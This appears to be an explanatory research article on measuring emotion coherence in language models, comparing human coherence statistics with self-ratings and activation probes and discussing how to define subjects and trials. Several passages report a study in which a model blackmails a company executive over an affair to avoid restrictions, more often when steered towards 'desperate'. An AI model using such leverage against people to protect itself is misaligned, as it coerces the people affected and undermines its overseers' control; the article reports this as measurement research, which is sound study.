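# Measuring emotion coherence in language models with statistics from human research

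## Emotion coherence in people and what can be measured in a language model

Emotion coherence is the degree to which the components of an emotional response change together. Psychologists usually count three components: what a person feels, how the person behaves (above all with the face and voice), and how the body responds, for instance with sweat or a faster heartbeat. Coherence is low if, for example, someone reports growing anger while smiling and has a steady pulse.

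In one kind of laboratory test of coherence, a person watches a sad film alone and turns a dial between "neutral" and "very sad" as the feeling changes. A camera records the person's face, and trained coders later use a dial to rate the sadness they see in it, second by second. Electrodes record skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become active. A five-minute film yields three series of about 300 numbers each, and the experimenter can check whether they move together. Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) ran an experiment of this kind in *The tie that binds?*

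With a language model, a conversation replaces the film. A simulated user and the model exchange messages for ten turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. At every turn, the experimenter asks the model to rate how happy it is from 0 to 9. The experimenter also computes a score from the model's internal numbers, intended to show where its processing lies between happy and sad. Each conversation produces ten ratings and ten internal scores. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) collected data like this from eight models.

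The arithmetic for comparing two such series is the same for people and language models, but the meaning of the result depends on choices that researchers who study people hardly notice making. None of those choices requires a view on whether a language model feels anything.

### Two views of what holds an emotion together

Most theorists agree that emotions involve feeling, behaviour and bodily response, but disagree about how these are connected. *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) follows the psychologist James Coan in sorting the main theories into two families.

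On the latent view, one central mechanism drives all the components of an emotion. The mechanism is called latent because researchers infer it from the components and don't observe it directly. Some theorists take it to be a product of evolution, some take it to be a cognitive appraisal of the situation, and some leave its nature open. In Coan's example, a bear charging at a person in the wilderness triggers fear, and the fear produces the dread, the pounding heart and the running. Read strictly, this view makes testable predictions. Coherence should increase with the intensity of the emotion, every pair of components should cohere about equally well, and the person and the setting should make little difference.

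On the emergent view, the components of an emotion assemble without such a mechanism. The charging bear poses several problems at once. The person has to get away, so they form a plan to flee. Fleeing takes effort, so the body prepares for it. The event is a matter of life and death, so the brain marks it as worth remembering. The person experiences the combination as fear only after these responses, perhaps some time later. Someone looking at a bear in a zoo may also call the feeling fear, but with hardly any bodily arousal and no urge to run, because the zoo poses none of those problems. Theorists who hold this view add that people reserve the word "fear" for episodes in which the components happen to occur together, which makes emotions seem more coherent in conversation than they are in the body.

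Mauss and colleagues explain why a strong correlation between emotional responses doesn't settle the dispute between the latent and emergent views. The latent view predicts that a person's dial rating, facial expression and skin response will jump together. The emergent view can also account for this, because the situations people meet are patterned. Danger to life, for example, tends to call for flight, alarm and physical effort together, so responses can coincide without anything inside the person coordinating them. Many emergent theories also assume a few basic dimensions, such as pleasantness and activation, along which responses may line up. With sensible qualifications, both views predict some coherence some of the time, so finding it doesn't show which is right.

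Low coherence is just as ambiguous. Paul Ekman, a leading proponent of a central mechanism, expected coherence only in people who were not trying to inhibit their feelings or expressions. Someone who smiles when they hear bad news may have a working fear or sadness mechanism and a habit of hiding its effects.

The same problem arises with a language model, and if anything it is worse. When a user writes that their dog has died, the model's reply might turn sombre, its self-rating might drop, and its internal score might shift towards sad. The correlation would look the same whether a single internal state caused all three changes or three largely separate computations each responded to the same sentence, as in the emergent view's account of the bear.

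### How strongly people cohere

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r. For two series x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator is large and positive when both series tend to be above or below their averages at the same moments. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the dial reads 1, 3, 6, 8, 7 at five moments of a film and coders rate the face 2, 2, 5, 9, 7, both series average 5. The products of the deviations sum to 34, the squared deviations sum to 34 and 38, and r = 34/√(34 × 38), or about .95. Adding two points to every face rating, or halving them all, would leave r unchanged. So r does not depend on how expressive a person is overall, and someone whose face barely moves can still be highly coherent if their expression rises and falls with the dial.

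This example is a within-subject correlation, which compares the same person at different moments. A between-subject correlation uses each person's averages to measure whether people who feel more than others also show more. The two correlations can differ, even in sign. Theories of emotion concern what happens inside a person as an emotion comes and goes, so Mauss and colleagues prefer the within-subject correlation.

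Their review found nine studies that had at least 50 participants, took continuous measurements during an emotional episode, and reported within-person correlations for particular pairs of components. The largest had 186 participants. The pooled results for the studies done in the United States were as follows:

| Pair of components | Mean r | Range across studies | US studies |
|---|---|---|---|
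| Experience with behaviour | .49 | .13 to .74 | 5 |
| Experience with physiology | .28 | .09 to .43 | 7 |

The count of seven comes from the review's text, but the review lists only six US studies that measured physiology, and two of those used the same 63 participants. The second row is therefore based on less independent evidence than it seems to be. Squaring r gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is about 24% for feeling and behaviour and about 8% for feeling and bodily response. A Cypriot study found correlations of .30 and .20 for the same two pairs. A Japanese study found .30 and .53, but it compared bodily responses with how aroused people felt, while the other studies used pleasantness or a particular emotion. Bodily responses seem to correlate more strongly with arousal than with those other measures of feeling.

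The coherence of about .5 found in people is a group average, and many individuals are far from it. Within a typical US study, individual correlations had a standard deviation of about .30 for behaviour and .25 for physiology. In the studies that reported extremes, the correlation between feeling and behaviour ranged from roughly −.7 in one person to .92 in another, and the correlation between feeling and physiology ranged from −.95 to .99. A strongly negative correlation between feeling and behaviour means that the person looked happier as they felt worse. Mauss and colleagues suggest that such people may be masking their feelings.

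These results fit poorly with the strict form of either theory. Behaviour follows feeling more closely than physiology does, coherence varies widely between people, and three of the five studies that tested whether coherence increases with stronger emotion found no such effect. This is evidence against a single mechanism driving everything equally, but average coherence is clearly not zero.

Before anyone holds a language model up against .49, a few details of how that number came about matter.

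Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between components of an emotion. By a standard result in test theory, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For example, if the reliabilities were .8 and .5, two perfectly correlated components would have an observed correlation of .63. An observed correlation of 1.0 is therefore unattainable with imperfect measures, and the true correlations in people are probably higher than the observed ones.

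The scoring method, by contrast, raises the reported correlations. Researchers shifted one series against the other by several seconds to allow for slow bodily responses, and in most studies they kept the largest correlation they found. Mauss and colleagues then dropped the minus signs to pool the results. In the Japanese study, felt arousal and skin conductance during a film clip chosen to provoke anger correlated at −.07 on average when the researchers kept each person's sign, and at .62 when they discarded it. A signed average for a language model is therefore not comparable to an unsigned average for people.

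The studies also differ in setting. The lowest figure for feeling and behaviour, .13, comes from the only one of the nine studies in which participants talked to another person, and some of them had instructions to suppress or rethink their emotions. The highest, .74, comes from a study in which people watched a film. On the surface, a chat with a language model is more like the conversation than the film, so the lower end of the human range may be the fairer comparison.

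### What a language model gives the experimenter to measure

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. The text produced this way from a prompt is called a completion. The context is all the text the model receives as input at a given step, including any instructions, the earlier turns and the part of the reply already written.

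Temperature and top-p settings control how random the sampling is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. A top-p of 0.9 limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Martorell and Bianchi generated their models' replies at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9. With settings like these, one prompt leads to many different completions. An experimenter can also restart from the same point in a conversation as often as needed, with no trace of earlier runs, which is impossible with a human participant.

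**Expressed text** corresponds to behaviour in people. A human coder or another language model can rate how happy or sad a reply sounds, much as coders in the film experiment rate a face.

**Self-rating** is the counterpart of the dial, at least in form. The experimenter asks for a number and the model produces a digit. That digit is partly random because it is sampled, and a single digit is coarse, so Martorell and Bianchi use the expected rating, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the probability the model gives each. If it gives "5" a probability of .6, "6" a probability of .3 and "4" a probability of .1, the expected rating is 5.2. Small shifts in those probabilities change the expected rating even when the most likely digit is still 5.

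**Internal activations** have no exact human counterpart. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand. These numbers are activations, and the running list that each layer reads and adds to is the residual stream. A direction in the space of these numbers may separate sad text from happy text, even though no single number is likely to mean "sad". A linear probe measures where a token's activations fall along such a direction.

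Martorell and Bianchi build theirs in a few steps. They put 20 to 24 neutral questions to a model twice, once with an instruction to adopt a happy manner and once a sad one. They average the activations over each reply, and then over all the happy replies and all the sad ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. They divide each coordinate by how much it varies within the two groups, so that a few wildly fluctuating numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length one. The probe score of any later token is then

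s = h · v

where h is the token's list of activations and v is the direction: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. A higher score means that the activations lie further towards the happy end. To pick a layer, they test which one best separates 40 texts that played no part in building the probe.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used another method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the patterns most prominent in emotionally neutral text.

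Sofroniew and colleagues also found strong correlations inside a model. They asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into a preference score for each activity. The score of the "blissful" probe, taken while the model read a description of the activity, correlated with that preference at r = .71. For "hostile" the correlation was −.74. These correlations are much stronger than the human ones, but they were calculated across 64 different activities, not over time. The team then added the "blissful" direction to the activations, a technique called steering, and the model's preference for the steered activities went up. This is evidence that the direction affects what the model does, which a correlation alone can't provide, but as the team stresses, it is not evidence of feeling.

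It is tempting to file the probe score under physiology, as the model's skin conductance. The comparison is weak in two places.

One is persistence. A sweating hand stays damp for a while after a scare. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion representations follow whichever emotion matters for the text at the current token. These representations do not by themselves keep a lasting record of any character's state, including that of the assistant the model plays, though the model can still recover that information from earlier tokens. A probe score can therefore change within a sentence, and an average over a whole reply is a different quantity from a score at the first token of the next reply. This makes the readout position, the token or span of tokens where the experimenter takes the score, part of the measurement.

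The measures may also be less independent in a language model than in people. Mauss and colleagues leave brain activity out of their list of components because the brain is where the other responses are represented. Activations have a similar role in a language model, which computes both its words and its ratings from them. Some association between probe score and output may therefore result from how the model is built, whereas in people any link between dial ratings and sweat gland activity has to run through the body. This makes the human figure of .28 for feeling and physiology a poor target for a probe, though it still shows how loose the connection can be in people, whose emotions nobody doubts.

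### Subject, trial and moment

In the film experiment, the choice of subject, trial and moment is obvious. The subject is the person, since the experimenter computes each correlation within one person, and that person's own average does not affect it. A trial is one showing of the film together with the responses to it, and a moment is one second.

For a language model, researchers have to decide all of this. Martorell and Bianchi's data show how much choice they have. Eight models each held one ten-turn conversation on each of 100 topics, for a total of 8,000 replies.

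A subject could be a model, which gives eight subjects with a thousand replies each, or a single conversation, which gives 800 subjects with ten replies each. It could also be the character a model is playing, if the instructions ask for a different one. Each choice removes a different average from the data, so the same 8,000 pairs of numbers can yield different correlations.

A person who sees the same film in two trials remembers it in the second. A language model can be given the same prompt a hundred times from an identical starting point, and its completions will differ only because of sampling. A hundred samples from one prompt give as many data points as one sample from each of a hundred prompts, but the variation in the first set comes from sampling, while the variation in the second comes mostly from differences in the prompts' content.

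Measuring coherence in a language model also requires defining a moment. A model's moments can be ordered by token or by turn, but the model has no built-in measure of time in seconds. The two components may also be available at different points, since a probe can give a score at every token, while a self-rating exists only where someone asks for one.

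## Choosing the subject: model, character, prompt or conversation

### Why psychologists compare people with themselves

Many studies of emotion coherence have relied on between-subject correlations, with inconsistent results. Mauss and colleagues report that correlations between feeling and behaviour range from small and negative to large and positive, and that correlations between feeling and physiology are usually weak or absent.

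Stable differences between people could explain much of this. Some people have lively faces and some have a fast resting pulse, whatever they feel, and these differences can hide a real link or produce a false one. Averages also discard timing. If someone's face matches their anxiety at the start and end of a stressful speech but not in the middle, an average over the whole speech won't show when they matched. Participants also have to rate themselves relative to other people, which may be hard. A within-subject correlation avoids these problems.

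A more basic problem is that a pattern across people may not hold within any one of them. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy in cognitive tasks. People who respond faster than others generally make fewer mistakes too, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying, so the correlation across people has the opposite sign to the correlation within a person.

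The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that a result about a group is sure to apply to its members only if the process is ergodic, which roughly means that everyone follows the same statistical process and that its average and variability stay constant over time. He thought psychological processes were extremely unlikely to meet these conditions, according to *Ergodicity in psychology* on the research-methods site Matilda. An emotional episode is a change, so almost by definition it does not stay constant. *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* (Molenaar and Campbell, 2009) concludes that researchers have to analyse variation within individuals when the conditions are not met.

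Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tested how much groups and individuals differ in six datasets. They found two to four times as much variance within individuals as within groups. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, one of their more striking results concerns fear and avoidance, which correlated only positively between people. When the correlation was measured within people, one subgroup showed none, and a few individuals seemed more likely to approach a situation when it frightened them.

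### Nine pairs of numbers, three correlations

Suppose three subjects each give three pairs of numbers, a self-rating from 0 to 10 followed by a probe score.

| Subject | Pairs (self-rating, probe score) | Averages | Within-subject r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) | (3, 2) | −1 |
| B | (5, 6), (6, 5), (7, 4) | (6, 5) | −1 |
| C | (8, 9), (9, 8), (10, 7) | (9, 8) | −1 |

Inside each subject, every extra point of self-rating comes with one point less on the probe. The averages, however, lie on a rising straight line, so the between-subject correlation is +1. Someone who ignores the subjects and pools all nine pairs gets

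r = 48 / √(60 × 60) = .80

The 48 is the sum of the products of deviations from the overall averages, which are 6 and 5. Differences between the subjects' averages contribute +54, and differences within subjects contribute −6. The subjects' averages are so far apart that the negative relationship within each subject reduces the total only slightly.

Subtracting each subject's averages first gives the within-subject correlation. Every subject's pairs then become (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), and the nine pairs together correlate at −1. The program rmcorr (repeated-measures correlation) does much the same by fitting one slope for all subjects and a separate intercept for each. *Longitudinal multi-omics of host–microbe dynamics in prediabetes* describes its use on repeated visits by the same participants, where differences in sex, age or body mass index could not confound the result. The researchers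 analyzed correlations between participants separately. Subjects' correlations can differ in sign, as some people's do, and a single slope can hide this, so each subject's correlation is worth reporting too.

Complete reversals like this one are probably uncommon. In a simulation that Kievit and colleagues cite, they appeared in 1.67% of random tables of three yes-or-no variables. Changes in the size of a correlation are much more common, and nobody can detect them from the pooled correlation alone.

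### What could count as a subject

In an experiment on language models, A, B and C could be three models, three characters that one model plays, or three conversations. The table also lists two smaller units, a prompt and a completion.

| Subject | Stays fixed | Varies | Population a result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | The trained model | Instructions, characters, topics, sampling | Similar uses of that model; other models only if the experiment includes many |
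| Character | The model and the instruction that sets the character | Situations, questions, sampling | That character in that model, or similar characters if the experiment includes several |
| Prompt | All the text before the reply | Sampling | Possible replies to that prompt |
| Conversation | The model, the opening instructions and the topic | Turns | Conversations of the same kind with that model |
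| Completion | The prompt and one series of random draws | Position in the text | Stretches of that one text |

A model's **weights** are the numbers it learned in training, and they are the same in every conversation. Treating each model's weights as one subject suits claims about models in general, for instance that larger ones are more coherent, but few experiments include enough models to support such claims. Martorell and Bianchi used eight, and with eight subjects a between-subject correlation of .5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.3 to .9. The models' average scores would also be hard to compare, because each model has its own probe and its own scale of activations. If one model scores 4 and another scores 2, the first isn't necessarily closer to the happy end of its scale. Within-subject correlations avoid this problem, because shifting or rescaling a model's scores doesn't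 change r.

Treating the model as the subject fails when it plays several characters. If one model plays a gloomy character (A), a neutral one (B) and a cheerful one (C), subtracting the model's average leaves the differences between the characters in place. The correlation is then +.80, although it is negative within each character. The experimenter could truthfully call +.80 a within-subject correlation because the model is the subject.

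An experimenter can set a **character** with a persona prompt, such as "You are a weary night nurse." It is hard to tell how varied a list of such prompts is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and averaged the activations for each role. Capturing 70% of the variance between roles took four dimensions in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The roles can still count as 275 subjects, just as people who differ mainly along a few personality traits are still separate people. But the main dimension ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ghosts and demons, so a hand-picked list of a dozen helpful professions would cover only one end of it.

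A character can also change partway through a conversation. In another of Lu and colleagues' experiments, the user gradually asked Qwen to focus on its own experience. Its activations drifted turn by turn away from the helpful-assistant end of that dimension, and it began to describe itself as conscious. A single average subtracted for that conversation would mix two characters.

A persona prompt may also change less than it seems to. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model pushed much deeper into the role did not. When the role-play is shallow, the self-rating might belong to Voldemort while much of the processing behind it still belongs to the assistant.

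If the subject is a **prompt**, only sampling varies, so a probe score taken before the reply starts is the same for every reply and can't be correlated with anything. Sofroniew and colleagues gave an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 six variants of a scenario in which it could blackmail a company executive to avoid restrictions, and sampled fifty responses to each. The variants that most often led to blackmail also tended to have higher scores on the "desperate" probe. But the scores on the prompt, and on the fixed text that opened the reply, were the same for all fifty responses to a variant, so the 300 responses have only six different scores.

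Across six prompts, a correlation has to exceed about .81 to be significant at the 5% level. Mistakenly treating the 300 responses as independent observations would lower that threshold to about .11.

A **conversation** is the closest match to one person watching one film. Each turn depends on the ones before it, and subtracting the conversation's average removes any constant effect of the topic. But a correlation estimated from ten turns is imprecise. If every conversation had a true correlation of .5 and its turns were independent, the observed correlations would have a standard deviation of about .25. That is close to the .30 found between people for feeling and behaviour, so a wide spread across ten-turn conversations is not in itself evidence that their true correlations differ.

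Subtracting a conversation's average can also remove what the experimenter wanted to study. Suppose both measures stay low throughout a conversation about a funeral and high throughout one about a wedding. Subtracting each conversation's average removes that difference and leaves only the smaller changes from turn to turn. An experimenter who wants to know whether the measures respond alike to different topics also needs to compare conversations with each other.

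Within a single **completion**, an experimenter can correlate probe scores with emotional tone across sentences. This rarely works with self-ratings, because a completion usually contains at most one.

### Why a thousand completions are not a thousand participants

A thousand completions from one prompt are most like one person answering the same question a thousand times and forgetting it each time. The completions differ only in the random draws, so it would be misleading to report "n = 1,000" as if each were a person. People in a study differ in upbringing, health and temperament, which is why a good sample of them supports conclusions about people who didn't take part.

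Sampling more completions from one model and prompt makes the estimate for that pair more precise, but adds no information about other models. If a quirk of training makes the model's self-ratings follow its probe scores, every completion shares the quirk. Giving each completion a different name and life story produces a sample of the characters this model can play, so the completions still aren't equivalent to human participants. How closely those characters resemble real people has to be tested separately.

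Completions are a good sample for questions about the model itself. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, the model used blackmail 22% of the time, and 72% of the time after the team added the "desperate" direction to its activations. Both rates describe this model's behavior in this scenario, so repeated sampling is the right way to estimate them. The standard error of a 22% rate is about 6 percentage points with 50 completions and about 1.3 with 1,000.

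Repeated completions can also show whether one model's text and self-ratings vary together when the prompt is constant. Some replies will be gloomier than others by chance, and the experimenter can ask for a self-rating after each reply to see whether the gloomier ones are followed by lower ratings. An experiment with many prompts and many completions of each contains a sample of prompts and a larger sample of completions, so the analysis has to separate the variance between prompts from the variance within them and cluster the error bars by prompt.

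### Whose emotion a probe score reflects

A sensible choice of subject doesn't guarantee that both components describe it. When an experimenter asks the assistant how happy it is, the answer is at least nominally about the assistant, but the probe score may be about someone else.

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion vectors, the directions used to compute their probe scores, from short stories the model wrote about fictional characters. They used activations only from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the character's emotion should be apparent. The procedure includes nothing specific to the assistant.

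To find out whose emotions the vectors follow, the team wrote eight messages to which the assistant would probably respond with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user complains that the assistant's last response was useless. Scores at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (r = .11) with scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The "loving" score rose at the colon in every scenario. Scores at the colon predicted scores during the reply better (r = .87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = .59).

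Emotion scores on the user's tokens don't always reflect the user's emotion, either. In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a life-threatening dose. The "terrified" score was higher during this message than during the same message with a safe dose. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the higher score as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation.

When a text describes two people, the emotion scores can switch between them. The team wrote 16 passages, each about two people with different emotions. When the text later referred back to one person, the score for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors similarly follow a character's emotions temporarily while Claude writes a story, and may return to Claude's own emotions at the end.

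The team also looked for a representation of emotion specific to the assistant. They built new probes from dialogues in which they set the human's and the assistant's emotions separately. The directions for the assistant's emotion during its own turns closely resembled those for the human's emotion during the human's turns. Another set of directions, nearly at right angles to these, represented the emotion of whoever was not speaking. Replacing the two labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same result. The model seems to distinguish the current speaker's emotion from the other speaker's, with no representation specific to the assistant.

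In a last attempt, the team trained a new probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotion or talked about something unrelated. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of unseen cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the team suspects that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The assistant might still have a lasting emotional state in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

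Beckmann and Butlin found something similar with the direction that separates the helpful assistant from other characters. In the conversation where Qwen drifts towards calling itself conscious, they kept the score on this direction near the assistant end, but only while the model was writing. The scores on the user's messages were almost the same with and without this intervention. That suggests the direction represents the user during the user's turns, although they tested one model on one conversation.

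An average over the wrong tokens can therefore combine two characters' emotions. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" score jumps when the model reads the executive's plea to keep an affair secret, and it is high again when the assistant decides to use the affair as leverage. Averaging the score over the whole transcript and correlating it with the assistant's self-rating would count the executive's desperation as the assistant's. Taking the score only from the assistant's reply, or from the colon just before it, removes most of this problem, but doesn't help if the reply is a story about somebody else. Conversations in which the user and the assistant should differ, such as an angry user with a calm assistant, are also worth including because they can reveal a probe that tracks the user's emotion instead of the assistant's.

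### Which entity a user is talking to

Philosophers have asked what a person addresses when they talk to a language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin set out the alternatives Chalmers considers:

- the **model**, defined by its architecture and weights
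- a **physical instance**, the hardware running the model
- a **virtual instance**, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware
- a **thread**, a chain of virtual instances that take over the same conversation from one another.

Chalmers rejects the model as the subject partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. This variation is also a problem for experimenters when one model plays several characters. Hardware is a poor subject too, because a service may process successive steps of one conversation in different cities, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

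The virtual instance and the thread differ only if the service switches models during a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers counts a single thread, while Beckmann and Butlin count two minds, because the new model can't use the internal information that the old one stored and has to build its own from the transcript. In a coherence experiment, the experimenter has to split the series at the switch, because a probe direction found in one model has no meaning in another's activations. It is better to use a model that can't change.

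Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, rejects all four candidates. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for anything psychological to persist. Birch compares this to a new doctor taking over a patient with the previous doctor's notes. Keeling and Street reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that two running instances of the same model, unlike two doctors, can duplicate each other's functions, so a character could have psychological continuity from one instance to the next. They acknowledge that this reply is harder to apply when a service sends different messages to models of different sizes.

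Beckmann and Butlin object that the transcript is far from the only connection. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens. They also ran a small experiment on the conversation in which Qwen calls itself conscious. Asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then shifted only the information it had stored while writing its earlier replies, by about 15% along the assistant direction, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model ten times out of ten. The stored information from earlier turns strongly affects later ones, so the turns of a conversation are not independent observations.

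Beckmann and Butlin propose two more candidates, which would change the calculation. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. A conversation that drifts from the assistant to another persona contains two subjects, each with its own average to subtract. On the model-persona view, every stretch in which the same persona is active belongs to one mind, even across conversations. If A, B and C are three conversations with the ordinary assistant, they are a single subject on this view, with a correlation of +.80, whereas treating them as separate subjects gives −1 for each. Beckmann and Butlin leave the choice open, and an experimenter can do the same by reporting both figures and stating which averages were subtracted for each.

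*This Is So Claude!* (2026) reviews a proposal with six ways to frame an AI's self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character and scaffolded system. A scaffolded system includes what surrounds the model, such as its tools and stored notes. If a product carries notes from one conversation to the next, ten conversations with the same user share a history and no longer count as ten separate subjects. The experimenter should either switch that memory off or treat each user account as the subject.

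## Correlating across trials: different prompts and repeated samples

The simplest way to measure coherence within a subject is to present many short stimuli and record one value of each of two components for every stimulus. The correlation between the two lists of values is a within-subject correlation across trials. The values don't have to be aligned second by second, as they do with a film. The result depends heavily on whether each value comes from a single trial or is an average of many. With a language model, it also depends on whether the trials are different prompts or repeated completions of one prompt.

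### Cartoons, quiz questions and pictures

In *Will the real relationship between facial expression and affective experience please stand up* (2005, reprinted from 1995), Ruch hypothesised that the correlation between face and feeling depends on how researchers compute it. People looked at 35 cartoons, and Ruch compared how amused they felt by each one with how much they smiled or laughed. For the median person, the correlation across cartoons was .71.

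The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein used a 45-question computerised quiz to surprise people. He measured how unexpected each answer was, how surprised the person felt, how much they slowed down on a second task, and whether their face showed surprise. All four measures correlated positively within people, but only unexpectedness and felt surprise correlated strongly. Felt surprise and facial expression correlated at .46.

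Amusement may be unusually coherent. In a review of laboratory experiments, Reisenzein (2013) found low coherence between feeling and facial expression for anger and fear, though a single study suggested that coherence for sadness may be high in specific situations. Weak emotions and deliberately hidden expressions did not seem to explain the low coherence. An experimenter who probes a language model for fear should therefore not expect coherence as high as that of people laughing at cartoons.

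Ruch and Reisenzein both correlated single trials, so each cartoon or question contributed one pair of numbers per person. Mauss and colleagues describe a variant by Rattel and colleagues (2020), who showed short film clips in random order and collected ratings only at the end of each clip. Since there was one rating per clip, they averaged the other responses over the clip, then calculated a correlation across clips for each person, with each clip as one trial.

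Other experimenters have used imagined scenes (48 of them in Brown and Schwartz, 1980) or photographs. Peter Lang and colleagues (1993) showed people 42 pictures and found a correlation of −.90 between pleasantness and activity in the muscle that draws the brows into a frown. This is far stronger than Reisenzein's .46, but Lang and colleagues averaged the ratings and muscle responses across participants before correlating them.

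### Why averages correlate more strongly

Suppose that every measurement is the sum of a signal, which depends on the stimulus, and noise, which is different on every trial. The reliability of the measurement is the signal's share of the variance. If the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, a single trial has a reliability of 1/(1 + 3) = .25. With two such measures, even signals that correlate at .9 produce an observed correlation of only

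.9 × √(.25 × .25) = .23

Averaging k trials with the same signal leaves the signal alone and divides the variance of the noise by k. If R is the reliability of one trial, the reliability of the average is

R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. For 20 trials it gives 5/5.75 = .87, and the expected correlation rises to .9 × .87 = .78.

| Trials in each average | Reliability | Expected r |
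|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .23 |
| 5 | .63 | .56 |
| 20 | .87 | .78 |
| 100 | .97 | .87 |

The link between the two components is equally strong in every row. One team could report .23 and another .78 without disagreeing about anything.

The calculation assumes that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other. If someone shifts in their chair and disturbs both the skin electrodes and the face recording, the two measures share noise, and averaging can lower the correlation.

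What the experimenter averages over also matters. The average of 20 responses by one person to the same picture still describes that person, but averaging 20 people's responses removes whatever is peculiar to each of them, such as one person's smile at a picture that makes everyone else frown. Lang and colleagues' correlation of −.90 is therefore good evidence that unpleasant pictures make people frown, but weak evidence about how closely any one person's frown follows their feelings.

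Some of the strongest correlations in language models are also of this kind. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of .71 between the "blissful" probe and a model's preferences, but each preference score summarised many choices. The result is therefore more comparable to Lang's figure than to Reisenzein's.

Averaging also leaves fewer points to correlate, which makes the estimate less precise. With 400 single trials, a correlation of .23 has a 95% confidence interval from about .13 to .32. If the experimenter averages them in 20 groups of 20, the correlation rises to .78, but its interval widens to about .52 to .91.

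### What differs between two completions of the same prompt

Giving a language model a different prompt is like showing a person another cartoon. The model's activations, reply and self-rating can all change.

Running the same prompt again differs from showing a person the same cartoon twice, because a language model has no mood that changes between runs. The weights and the context determine its activations at the end of the prompt and the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. A probe score or an expected rating taken at that point is therefore the same on every repeat, and only the sampled digit can vary.

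In practice the repeated values may differ in a late decimal place. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and a server may change that order depending on how many requests it is handling. These differences are usually too small to matter for a probe score, but r does not depend on scale. Two series that vary by 0.00001 can correlate at .9, so it helps to check the standard deviations before the correlation.

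Completions of the same prompt don't meaningfully differ until sampling picks a different token. If a user writes that their dog has died, one reply might begin with "I'm" and another with "Losing". The contexts then differ, so the activations and probabilities do too, and the replies can drift further apart with every token. At each step, the calculation is still fixed given the text so far. A correlation across completions is therefore a correlation across different texts.

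The reply is part of the context when the model produces the rating, so if gloomier replies are followed by lower self-ratings, the model may simply be rating the mood of the text. It might give the same low rating if the experimenter had written the gloomy reply. Matching each reply with the rating from another completion to the same prompt shows how much of the correlation comes from the prompt, but does not rule out this explanation for the rest.

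Variation between completions of the same prompt can be signal or noise, depending on the question. An experimenter who wants to know whether sadder prompts lead to both lower probe scores and lower self-ratings can average over each prompt's completions to remove sampling variation. But that variation is needed to test whether the two components vary together when the prompt stays the same, so the completions should not be averaged for that test.

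### How much self-ratings vary

Repeated completions are no use for calculating correlations if the ratings are always the same. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire, with 50 separate runs for each condition. For 30% of question-condition combinations, all 50 runs produced the same score. For five of the six models, the standard deviation averaged only 2% to 4% of the mean.

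The expected rating can pick up smaller changes than a single-digit answer can, but it is also constant across runs if the question comes straight after a fixed description of the patient. The experimenter has to put something that varies between runs before the question, such as a freshly sampled reply.

*Stable Personas* (2026) also found that differences between repeated conversations with the same character accounted for only about 5.5% of the variance in self-reports. Self-reports were steady within conversations as well. For the characters with the most intense symptoms, they rose by an average of 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character. Self-reports can therefore stay nearly constant while the text clearly changes.

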